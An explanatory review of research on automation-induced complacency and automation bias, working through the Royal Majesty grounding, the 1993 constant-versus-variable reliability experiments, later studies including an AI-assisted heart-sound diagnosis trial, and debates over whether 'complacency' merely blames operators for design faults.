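# Automation-induced complacency and its link to automation bias

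## What are automation complacency and automation bias?

Automation-induced complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to check it too little, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Both ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early research concerned pilots, though one of the best-documented cases happened at sea.

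### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. At about 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. The officers on watch thought the ship was about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the trouble to a cable connection at the GPS antenna, which separated about 52 minutes after the ship left port (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). According to an earlier NTSB letter (1995), the owner's staff found that the cable's shield wire had separated from the connection. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from a known starting point, the heading and the speed.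 This estimate didn't account for drift caused by wind and current. The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions, so it no longer corrected for the drift as wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship steadily off its track.

The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their watch. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had chosen not to have the autopilot check for that flag, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned course.

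The officers were relying on a different alarm, which sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, using the same gyrocompass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm did not sound.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart and the console would always agree. To get the coordinates, they had to read the screen that displayed SOL and DR. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, showed the true position when the ship grounded. The chief officer recalled comparing the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding their positions about a mile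 apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached at least 15 miles a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

Observations outside the ship then began to conflict with the map. Early that evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, but he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck well to the west. On the next watch the second officer never saw the following buoy, but he told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them.

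The NTSB's statement of probable cause first listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. The other causes were the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. The investigators also considered that the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, which may have led the officers to think that a second, independent source of position was unnecessary.

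The investigators drew on psychology to explain what happened. They cited the 1993 experiments on complacency by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, and work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka on how automation biases decisions. The complacency research fits the crew's lapse of monitoring, in which they read coordinates off a screen for a day and a half without taking in the letters DR. When they later trusted a map display over red lights and breaking water, they were judging between conflicting pieces of evidence, which fits the research on automation bias.

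### Where "complacency" came from

The word "complacency" was used in aviation long before anyone ran an experiment on it. In April 1976 NASA, under an agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration, opened a confidential system through which anyone in aviation could report a hazard. It received 1,464 reports in three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) summarised that first quarter in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* and listed automation among the matters they meant to study. One of their examples is an earlier, smaller case similar to the Royal Majesty, in which radar processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes while the controllers' screens still looked normal.

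NASA's analysts used complacency as a code for classifying such incidents. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, repeats their definition of it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey credited the wording to Billings and colleagues, although the word "complacency" does not occur in that first quarterly report.

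The definition mixes a mood (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is fine) and a behaviour (not watching). An analyst can often establish from an incident report that nobody was watching. The mood and the belief are harder to establish, and an analyst can be tempted to infer them from the fact that something went wrong.

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied airline cockpits, questioned the term in a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a passage from the paper in which experience, training and knowledge all lead to complacency, which then makes crews hurry through checklists, neglect their instruments, take shortcuts and use poor judgement. If complacency can lead to any of these, finding it in an accident gives an investigator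 little idea of what to fix.

Wiener reported a survey of 100 highly experienced airline captains in which more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. He took the result seriously as a reason to investigate what mechanism, if any, lay behind the label. The 1993 experiments were an attempt to find it.

Researchers have still not agreed on a definition of complacency. SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference, lists terms that writers have equated with it, including overconfidence, a "low index of suspicion", a trait that dulls awareness of danger, and loss of situation awareness (no longer grasping what is going on). These terms describe different kinds of things, since a trait stays with someone for years but a pilot can lose situation awareness in a minute.

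Parasuraman and Manzey looked for what the various definitions had in common and arrived at a working definition with three features:

- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires.
- The shortfall has an observable effect on the system's performance, usually a failure that the person misses or catches very late.

Complacency in this sense no longer depends on self-satisfaction. Operators are complacent if they check too seldom and miss a failure, whether they feel smug or anxious.

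This definition lets experimenters measure complacency, but they must first decide how much checking is enough. That is fairly easy on a ship's bridge, because navigators traditionally used at least two independent sources of position. Many jobs have no such rule. Whether someone counts as complacent also depends partly on luck. An officer who had ignored the GPS screen on every earlier voyage would not have counted as complacent, as long as the antenna cable stayed connected and nothing else went wrong.

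### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Mosier and Skitka approached the subject from the study of decisions. In 1996 they described automation bias as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works. Under this definition, people show automation bias only when they rely on the cues instead of carefully seeking and processing information themselves. A doctor who skips examining a patient because a computer has already produced a diagnosis shows automation bias, but one who reads the diagnosis, examines the patient and then agrees with the computer does not, even if the diagnosis later proves wrong.

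Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission, which Parasuraman and Manzey illustrated with car navigation. An omission error is a failure to act on something because the automation did not signal it, as when a driver misses a motorway exit that the device never announced. A commission error is following an automated recommendation or alert that is wrong, as when a driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street because the device recommended the turn. Road signs were there in both cases, but the first driver had to look for them without a prompt, while the second acted on a prompt and either overlooked the sign or disregarded it.

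Omission errors are easy to find in the Royal Majesty case. The position alarm did not sound, and the NTSB thought the crew had probably taken its silence to mean that the GPS was working properly. The second officer's conduct in the last two hours was closer to a commission error, since he kept to the course on the map despite the lookouts' reports.

An omission error also closely resembles the result of complacency, because in both cases a person fails to notice something the automation failed to report. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in 2010 to explain this overlap. The two ideas developed separately largely because researchers were studying different kinds of work.

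Complacency research mostly concerns supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process, often while doing something else. The standard example is an autopilot holding a course. The person's job is to notice when the automation stops working properly, and experimenters measure how many failures people detect, how quickly they detect them, and how often they check the process.

Research on automation bias mostly concerns decision aids, which offer an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. Experimenters make the aid wrong or silent some of the time, leave the correct information available elsewhere, and see whether people find it. Real workplaces often combine decision aids with automation that acts on its own. The Royal Majesty's autopilot steered the ship by itself, while the map beside it helped the officers decide whether a blip on the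 radar was the right buoy.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

In this field, reliability is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly. An aid that is right 99 times in 100 is 99 per cent reliable. This figure is an average, so a supervisor can learn little from it about whether the aid is wrong in a particular case.

A system's reliability affects how much checking is worth doing. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and its supervisor checks one in ten at random, catching every failure among those checked. If *r* is the system's reliability and *c* is the share of cases checked, the expected number of missed failures is 1,000 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*). At 99 per cent reliability, the supervisor would miss 9 failures. At 90 per cent, the same supervisor would miss 90, and would have to check 91 per cent of the cases to miss only 9. So people who check a good system less than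 a poor one are not necessarily making a mistake. Problems arise when they check less than the stakes justify or when, as on the Royal Majesty, their checks rely on the same faulty source as the system.

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse, and accident reports often give evidence of only one of them. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while reliance is their behaviour, such as using the system, following it, or leaving it unchecked. The two often go together, but an officer who trusts the GPS completely may still check the Loran-C because the master insists on it, and an overworked officer may leave a system they doubt running because they have no time to do the job by hand.

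In experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron summarises, students classified characters as letters or numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target, and they could hand the classifying over to an automated system. About 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent when the workload was high. Use did not fall after the automation had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. These figures are not a reliable measure of trust, since being busy is a reason to rely on a machine whatever one thinks of it.

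The distinction matters just as much for AI systems. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses "automation bias" to mean relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Its evidence includes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they held favourable attitudes towards AI or if correcting them took extra effort. The effect of attitudes is a matter of trust, but the effect of effort need not be, because someone can doubt a suggestion and still leave it in place to avoid the work of changing it.

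## Does steady reliability make people miss automation failures?

An early laboratory experiment found no reliable evidence of complacency, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. In the late 1980s, planners of US air traffic control wanted to give controllers computer aids that would point out a developing problem and suggest solutions. Some people worried that controllers who relied on such an aid would get worse at catching its rare failures. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, tested this on a simulated radar display, with and without an aid. Parasuraman and Manzey report that the aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late.

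Two failures per person provide little data. Another likely reason for the null result is that the participants' only job was to watch a screen, so no other task drew their attention away from it. A pilot or a ship's officer, by contrast, supervises automation while also flying, navigating or talking on the radio.

### The 1993 experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in total, using a flight simulation on a desktop computer over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did two tasks by hand while the computer did a third. In the other, they only monitored the automated task.

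Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the set-up in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report on the main experiment. Each of 24 adults used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while the computer monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a fault made the pointer on one of the gauges shift away from the middle. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault cleared by itself, so participants who missed it got no sign that they had.

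The experimenters told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. They also told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, since the computer was handling the gauges. The second instruction may have lowered detection in every group, but it can't explain a difference between groups because all of them heard it.

The automation's reliability differed between participants. For some it stayed constant, either high (the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, or 87.5 per cent) or low (9 of the 16, or 56.25 per cent). For the others it was variable, switching between these two levels every ten minutes and averaging about 72 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the low level as 52 per cent, but the 1992 report and a later study using the same levels both give 56.25.

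According to the review, the constant-reliability group caught 33 per cent of the automation's failures and the variable-reliability group caught 82 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. The 1993 paper reports that the effect began at about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied, which supports the suspicion about Thackray and Touchstone's null result.

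Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations. Both groups had been similarly good at detecting faults manually during practice. The variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. It also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so its better monitoring did not come from neglecting those tasks.

For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters turned the automation off, and participants had to handle all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant group improved, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that it never caught up with the variable group. So whatever people had learned about the gauges in the previous hour and a half or so persisted at least briefly after the automation stopped working.

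### High, low and the arithmetic of misses

Among people whose automation had constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the level was high or low. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. It is important to their case because it suggests that the variable group did not do well simply because more frequent failures kept people alert. The constant-low group faced seven failures in every block, against an average of four and a half for the variable group, and did not do as well.

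The comparison between high and low constant reliability is weak, though. The 24 participants were split across two constant levels and two orders of alternation, leaving only about six in each group, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In a larger experiment with 120 non-pilots and three levels of reliability, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that high constant reliability increased complacency. The 1993 result is therefore better evidence that constancy matters than that the level of reliability doesn't.

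A detection rate also does not show how many failures there were to detect. The table below uses pooled averages to calculate what would happen to 100 faults under each arrangement. These figures are not experimental results, and they assume that both constant groups caught the same 33 per cent.

| Reliability | Faults the automation leaves to the person | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant, 87.5% | 12.5 | about 8 |
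| Constant, 56.25% | 43.75 | about 29 |
| Variable, averaging 71.9% | 28.1 | about 5 |

The variable arrangement leaves fewer faults undetected than even the constant-high one, but only by about three in 100, a much smaller margin than the detection rates of 82 and 33 per cent suggest. It achieves this by making the person deal with more than twice as many automation failures. If people still caught a third of what the automation missed, a constant system would need to be only about 92.5 per cent reliable to match the variable one. At 99 per cent, it would leave fewer faults undetected even if the person caught none of them.

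Parasuraman and colleagues were concerned with what happens when a system that normally works 99 or 100 per cent of the time stops working altogether. The outcome then depends on whether the person notices, not on the system's average reliability. Their 1993 result is therefore not a reason to make machines worse from time to time.

### Why would variability help?

Parasuraman and colleagues based the experiment's design on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that people form when they first encounter something in a particular context and that hardens when they keep encountering it in the same way. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload all encourage it. The researchers reasoned that people would make up their minds too soon about automation that always behaved the same way, while inconsistent automation would keep them from doing so. They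 predicted that the two groups would perform similarly at first and then diverge, which is roughly what happened.

This result gives some support to Langer's idea but does not settle it, because the experimenters inferred the mindset from the misses, and other processes could produce the same curve.

One possible explanation is simple learning. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) built a computer model of an operator from a network of simple units. Connectionist models learn by adjusting the strength of the links between units, so they can develop a habit without anything like an opinion about the automation. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the improvement that comes from briefly returning the task to the operator. Farrell and Lewandowsky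 already knew about all these findings, so the fit shows that learning could be enough to produce complacency. It doesn't establish that people become complacent this way.

Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn studied the effect of briefly returning an automated task to people. Their paper appears in a US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Eighteen non-pilots did the same three tasks for 90 minutes. During the first 40 minutes, with the gauges automated, they caught about 35 per cent of the automation failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges manually for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, their detection rate averaged about 62 per cent, higher than that of a control group whose automation had stayed on throughout.

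The manual spell helped about equally whether everyone in a group got it at the fixed time or only those whose monitoring had been poor. The benefit faded over time, but in a further experiment a second manual spell half an hour after the first helped maintain it.

The manual spell may have worked by breaking the routine, as Langer's idea would suggest. It also gave people ten minutes of practice at finding faults, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. However, in another paper in Morrison's collection, a preliminary analysis by Hilburn and colleagues suggested that performance got worse as the number of switches between manual and automatic control went up.

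Evidence linking missed failures to the trust people report is weak, although trust is a more familiar explanation. On this account, people come to trust steady automation and stop checking it. The 1993 results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of this account. One group's automation missed nearly half of all faults, while the other's missed one in eight. The first group should have trusted its automation less and watched it more closely, yet the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. Perhaps the people with the worse automation did not realise how bad it was, since the failures they missed left no trace.

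### Did the effect hold up?

Outside a laboratory, people would soon stop using automation that failed twice every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this objection in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were still worse at noticing this failure than at noticing an engine fault when they monitored the gauges manually. They were also more likely to catch it if it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the gauges did equally well in both periods.

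Another objection was that people might not have been looking at the gauges, which sat at the edge of the screen while the manual tasks were in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre, and 12 non-pilots again monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. The study was small, with six people in each condition, but it shows that moving the automated task to the centre isn't enough to prevent poor monitoring.

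Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated the 1993 experiment and again found the difference between constant and variable reliability. Replication by a separate team is useful because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh contributed to so much of the early evidence.

The problem affects experts too. One experiment in Morrison's collection compared eight experienced pilots with 12 non-pilots. The pilots did better overall, but they caught about 70 per cent of engine faults by hand and only about 55 per cent of the failures once the gauges were automated. They also benefited from a spell of manual control. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

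These experiments all count missed failures, but a miss does not by itself prove that the person was checking too little, so it helps to know where people were looking. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers using an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lighter workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no aid.

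Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements. According to the 2010 review, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. This is more direct evidence of reduced checking than the gauge experiments provide, and it comes from professionals doing something close to their real job. However, it does not address the difference between constant and variable reliability, for which the evidence still comes mostly from one simulated cockpit with four gauges.

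### When nobody notices the change

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 shows how changes in an AI system's reliability can cause problems. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero.

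As the AI became less accurate, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians must have followed about 42 per cent of its recommendations there. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could have scored 100 per cent by reversing the AI's answer each time.

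Few participants realized how unreliable the system had become. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues had half of the physicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's, expecting this precaution to help. In the last block, however, this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided first answers had not become less accurate over the session, although their confidence in them fell. But in that last block, every time they changed an answer to match the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues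 tentatively suggest that these physicians had come to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

The trial did not test the 1993 finding, so these results do not refute it. Reliability only decreased, every participant completed the blocks in the same order, and no comparison group had constant reliability. In the final block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was broken, so the mismatch may partly explain the results there. The physicians also had only one task, and people watching the gauges caught nearly everything when that was their only task.

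That last difference suggests that variable reliability works only when people can tell that the automation is wrong. A displaced pointer is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Non-pilots caught more than 75 per cent of the engine faults when they had to find them by hand, and each fault they caught that the automation had missed gave them evidence about its reliability. A heart murmur is much harder to be sure of. The physicians listened to every recording and could replay it as often as they liked, but when they disagreed with the AI, they got no feedback on who was right. They could therefore have attributed ten disagreements in a row to difficult patients rather than to errors by the AI.

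If Langer's idea is correct, variability protects people by stopping them from settling on a view of the automation, so it is hard to see how it could protect someone who can't tell that the automation has changed. A learning account like Farrell and Lewandowsky's is more compatible with people adapting without being aware of it. But they would still need some signal to learn from, and the physicians had very little.

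## Is "complacency" an explanation or a way of blaming the operator?

The physicians in the heart-sound trial listened to every recording, yet they could easily be called complacent. Critics of the word "complacency" argue that missing a failure doesn't prove anyone checked too little, that the word is only another name for the miss, and that using it means blaming operators for designers' mistakes.

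### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied attention, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure is not in itself evidence of complacency. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. If an automated system hardly ever fails, it may be sensible to look at it only now and then. To show complacency, researchers need a normative model, which states how much checking would be right for the task, and evidence that the person did less.

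In 2003 Moray classified monitors by how often they check. A complacent monitor checks less often than the normative model prescribes, a sceptical monitor checks more often, and a "eutactic" monitor checks exactly as often. Unlike Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition, these terms don't depend on whether anything went wrong, so a eutactic monitor can still miss a failure and a complacent one may miss none.

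The sampling theorem, a result from signal engineering, offers one possible norm. If the fastest variation in a signal is *W* cycles per second, an observer needs at least 2*W* samples per second to reconstruct it. For a pointer that swings back and forth once every ten seconds, that means looking at least every five seconds. John Senders tested whether people watch instruments this way. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe his first published experiment, in which five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked more often at faster dials, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. Each extra cycle per second brought 2.44 extra looks per second, not far from the theoretical 2.

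When Senders gave five high-school students six dials, the line was still nearly straight but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W* looks per second. For the fastest dial (*W* = 0.48), the theorem requires 0.96 looks per second and the line gives about 0.47. For the slowest (*W* = 0.03), the theorem requires only 0.06 and the line gives about 0.20. In Moray's terms, the same students were complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest. However, an observer who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks. By that standard, the fastest dial requires 0.48 looks per second, and the students were almost exactly eutactic in watching it. So even in a simple monitoring job, whether someone counts as complacent can depend on which norm the researcher picks.

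People don't look on a fixed schedule, either. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed that what an observer reads on a dial affects how soon they look at it again, though they advised caution about the parts of their theory they had not yet tested. Eisma and colleagues tested the idea on 86 students using modern eye tracking. How likely the students were to look at a dial did depend on its pointer's angle and speed. Their looking also matched the theorem more closely when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display rather than at its outer edges. Some apparent complacency may therefore result from where the designer placed the dials.

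The theorem also has limits as a standard for supervising automation. It suits pointers that move continuously at known rates, which few real jobs have. Nobody on the Royal Majesty could have known how often an antenna cable would come loose. The theorem also ignores the fact that looking at one instrument delays looking at the others. Carbonell, another early modeller of instrument-watching, accounted for this by treating the instruments as a queue. In his model, the observer should next check the instrument that carries the greatest risk, given both the chance that it has gone out of bounds and the damage if it has.

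An example with invented figures shows how much costs matter. Suppose one fault occurs every minute and stays visible for ten seconds, and the person can catch a fault the automation missed only by looking during that time. If the automation's reliability is *r*, a look at a random moment has a (1 − *r*) × 10/60 chance of finding a missed fault.

| Reliability | Chance that a look finds a missed fault | A look pays if a miss costs more than |
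|---|---:|---:|
| 88% | 2% | 50 looks |
| 52% | 8% | 12.5 looks |

These reliabilities are close to the two levels in the 1993 experiments. If missing a failure is 30 times as bad as making a check, a eutactic monitor would check the less reliable system every ten seconds and never check the more reliable one. That person would miss every failure of the more reliable system without being complacent. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, a eutactic monitor would check both systems every ten seconds.

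In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They report that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The illustration gives the same result when misses are serious enough, so the finding doesn't conflict with Moray's argument. But the finding makes it harder to excuse operators on the grounds that their automation was reliable.

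Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency. If steady reliability made people complacent, their monitoring should get worse with experience, but these participants seemed to be slowly learning the job.

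This is a good argument against defining complacency as growing contentment, but a weaker one against the behavioural definition, because someone can improve and still check less than the optimum. A cost figure also doesn't distinguish looking too seldom from looking at the wrong moments. Moray's objection therefore holds against anyone who infers complacency from missed failures alone, as a reader of the 1993 detection rates might. It doesn't rule out complacency where researchers set a norm and measure checking against it, as Bahner and colleagues later did.

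Scepticism can also do harm if it leads people to overrule a system that is more accurate than they are. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular article that draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, reports that when an AI system is more accurate than its user, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In one study the article cites, experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time when diagnosing lung cancer from scans, and an AI system was right 80 per cent of the time. If there were only two possible answers and the errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements. A radiologist who overruled the AI in every disagreement would therefore be less accurate than the AI alone. A norm for using decision aids has to cover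 how people act on their doubts as well as how often they check.

### Is complacency a "folk model"?

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel saw a more basic problem than a missing norm. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, roughly a common-sense explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nobody can falsify them, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed that human factors research focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

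Complacency is a circular explanation for why the ship's officers overlooked the letters DR on the GPS screen, because the evidence that they were complacent is that they overlooked the letters.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with a defence of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three constructs that Dekker and Hollnagel, or Dekker and David Woods in an earlier paper, had criticised in similar terms. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers could measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and could distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the charge that the constructs were unfalsifiable. Their defence did not cover complacency, but Parasuraman and Manzey extended it to complacency in their 2010 review.

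The extension works best against the charge of unfalsifiability. If researchers set a norm in advance and record how often people check, they can find that someone who missed a failure was not complacent. Experiments can also produce evidence against the idea, as Thackray and Touchstone's did. But the charge would still apply to anyone who treated complacency as a hidden tendency and explained away every case where it didn't appear.

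Whether a measured definition of complacency escapes the charge of relabelling depends on the data. If complacency just means a low detection rate, it can't explain that rate. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-movement data go further by showing that the controllers looked less, but they don't show why. Farrell and Lewandowsky's computer model offers one answer, learning, which requires no smugness or misplaced confidence. Under a measured definition, then, complacency is a pattern of behaviour that needs an explanation. This is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, although it means no longer using the word to explain accidents.

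People can overuse the word "complacency" however it is defined. According to Aerossurance, the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found that the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", which appeared in 75 per cent of them. In one near miss near Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site while trains were running and come to no harm, so it assumed it could do the same after lunch. All the workers agreed that complacency had played a part. But they had no automated system to monitor, so experiments on automation can't explain what they did.

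Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators should instead ask how people perceived a risk and how much risk they were willing to tolerate. This is useful in practice because a worker who doesn't know about a danger needs different help from one who knows and goes ahead anyway. But perception and tolerance of risk are also states of mind that investigators must infer, so the proposal doesn't fully answer Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism.

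### The operator or the design?

Moray and Inagaki objected on moral as well as statistical grounds. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in poor design. The 1993 experiments partly support their point. The constant and variable groups differed in how their automation behaved, so there is little reason to conclude that one group had a worse attitude to the job.

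In breast-cancer screening, expert readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, while a computer marks areas that they might have overlooked. In a 2004 study, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues looked at cancers that the computer had left unmarked. Readers working without the computer's help detected 46 per cent of them, but readers with its help detected only 21 per cent.

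Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that complacency could not account for the effects they had found, though it seems the obvious cause of what looks like a textbook omission error. They said the effects could occur even among readers who reported mistrusting the tool, and described several other ways an alerting tool could make people miss things.

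Readers might search an image less thoroughly when it has no marks. That can be a sensible habit to learn, since a missing mark usually means there is nothing to find. Or they might see a suspicious area but want stronger evidence before acting on it. A screening programme can handle only so many recalls, so if the computer's marks lead to more of them, readers have a reason to be stricter about everything else. Some readers might also, against the procedure, cancel a recall they had already decided on just because the computer had marked nothing.

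False alarms cause a different problem. Radiologists want to know why the computer marked each spot, and working this out takes time and attention away from the rest of the image. If a correct mark sits among several obviously false ones, a radiologist may dismiss them all and miss a cancer the computer had found. Relying on the computer more would have helped in that case.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Alberdi and colleagues associate complacency with contentment and a failure to look carefully, and their diagram of causes shows it as handing responsibility to the tool. Under a purely behavioural definition, a reader who searches too little because of time pressure is complacent, however anxious they feel. The stricter reader is a harder case for that definition, because they have already looked at the right spot and seen the suspicious area, so more checking wouldn't help.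 The figures of 46 and 21 per cent can't show which of these mechanisms was at work, or in what proportions.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. An employer who thinks readers are complacent might make them record a provisional decision before they see the computer's marks. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could fail if the real problem is a stricter standard for recalls, and could make things worse if the extra step adds to time pressure. The heart-sound trial gives the warning some support, since the physicians who answered first did worse in the final block than those who didn't. Reducing the number of false marks might do more good than telling readers to concentrate.

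Designers also need to look beyond average results. In the mammography work, the computer helped some readers with some cases and hindered others. A tool can therefore improve the overall figures while moving risk from one group of patients to another.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the complaint about blame to the whole field. They argue that human factors has treated the variability of human behaviour as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design and automation, although systems work largely because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training. Pilots did not know about the software that could push the nose down, so closer monitoring would hardly have prepared them for it.

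That is a strong case against blaming pilots, but it's weak evidence about complacency, which concerns people who know about a system but check it too little. The Royal Majesty is a more typical case because both explanations apply. The officers could have compared the GPS with the Loran-C, and the autopilot's manufacturer could have made the autopilot respond when the GPS flagged its data as invalid. An investigator can accept both explanations, though changing the autopilot would also have protected every later crew.

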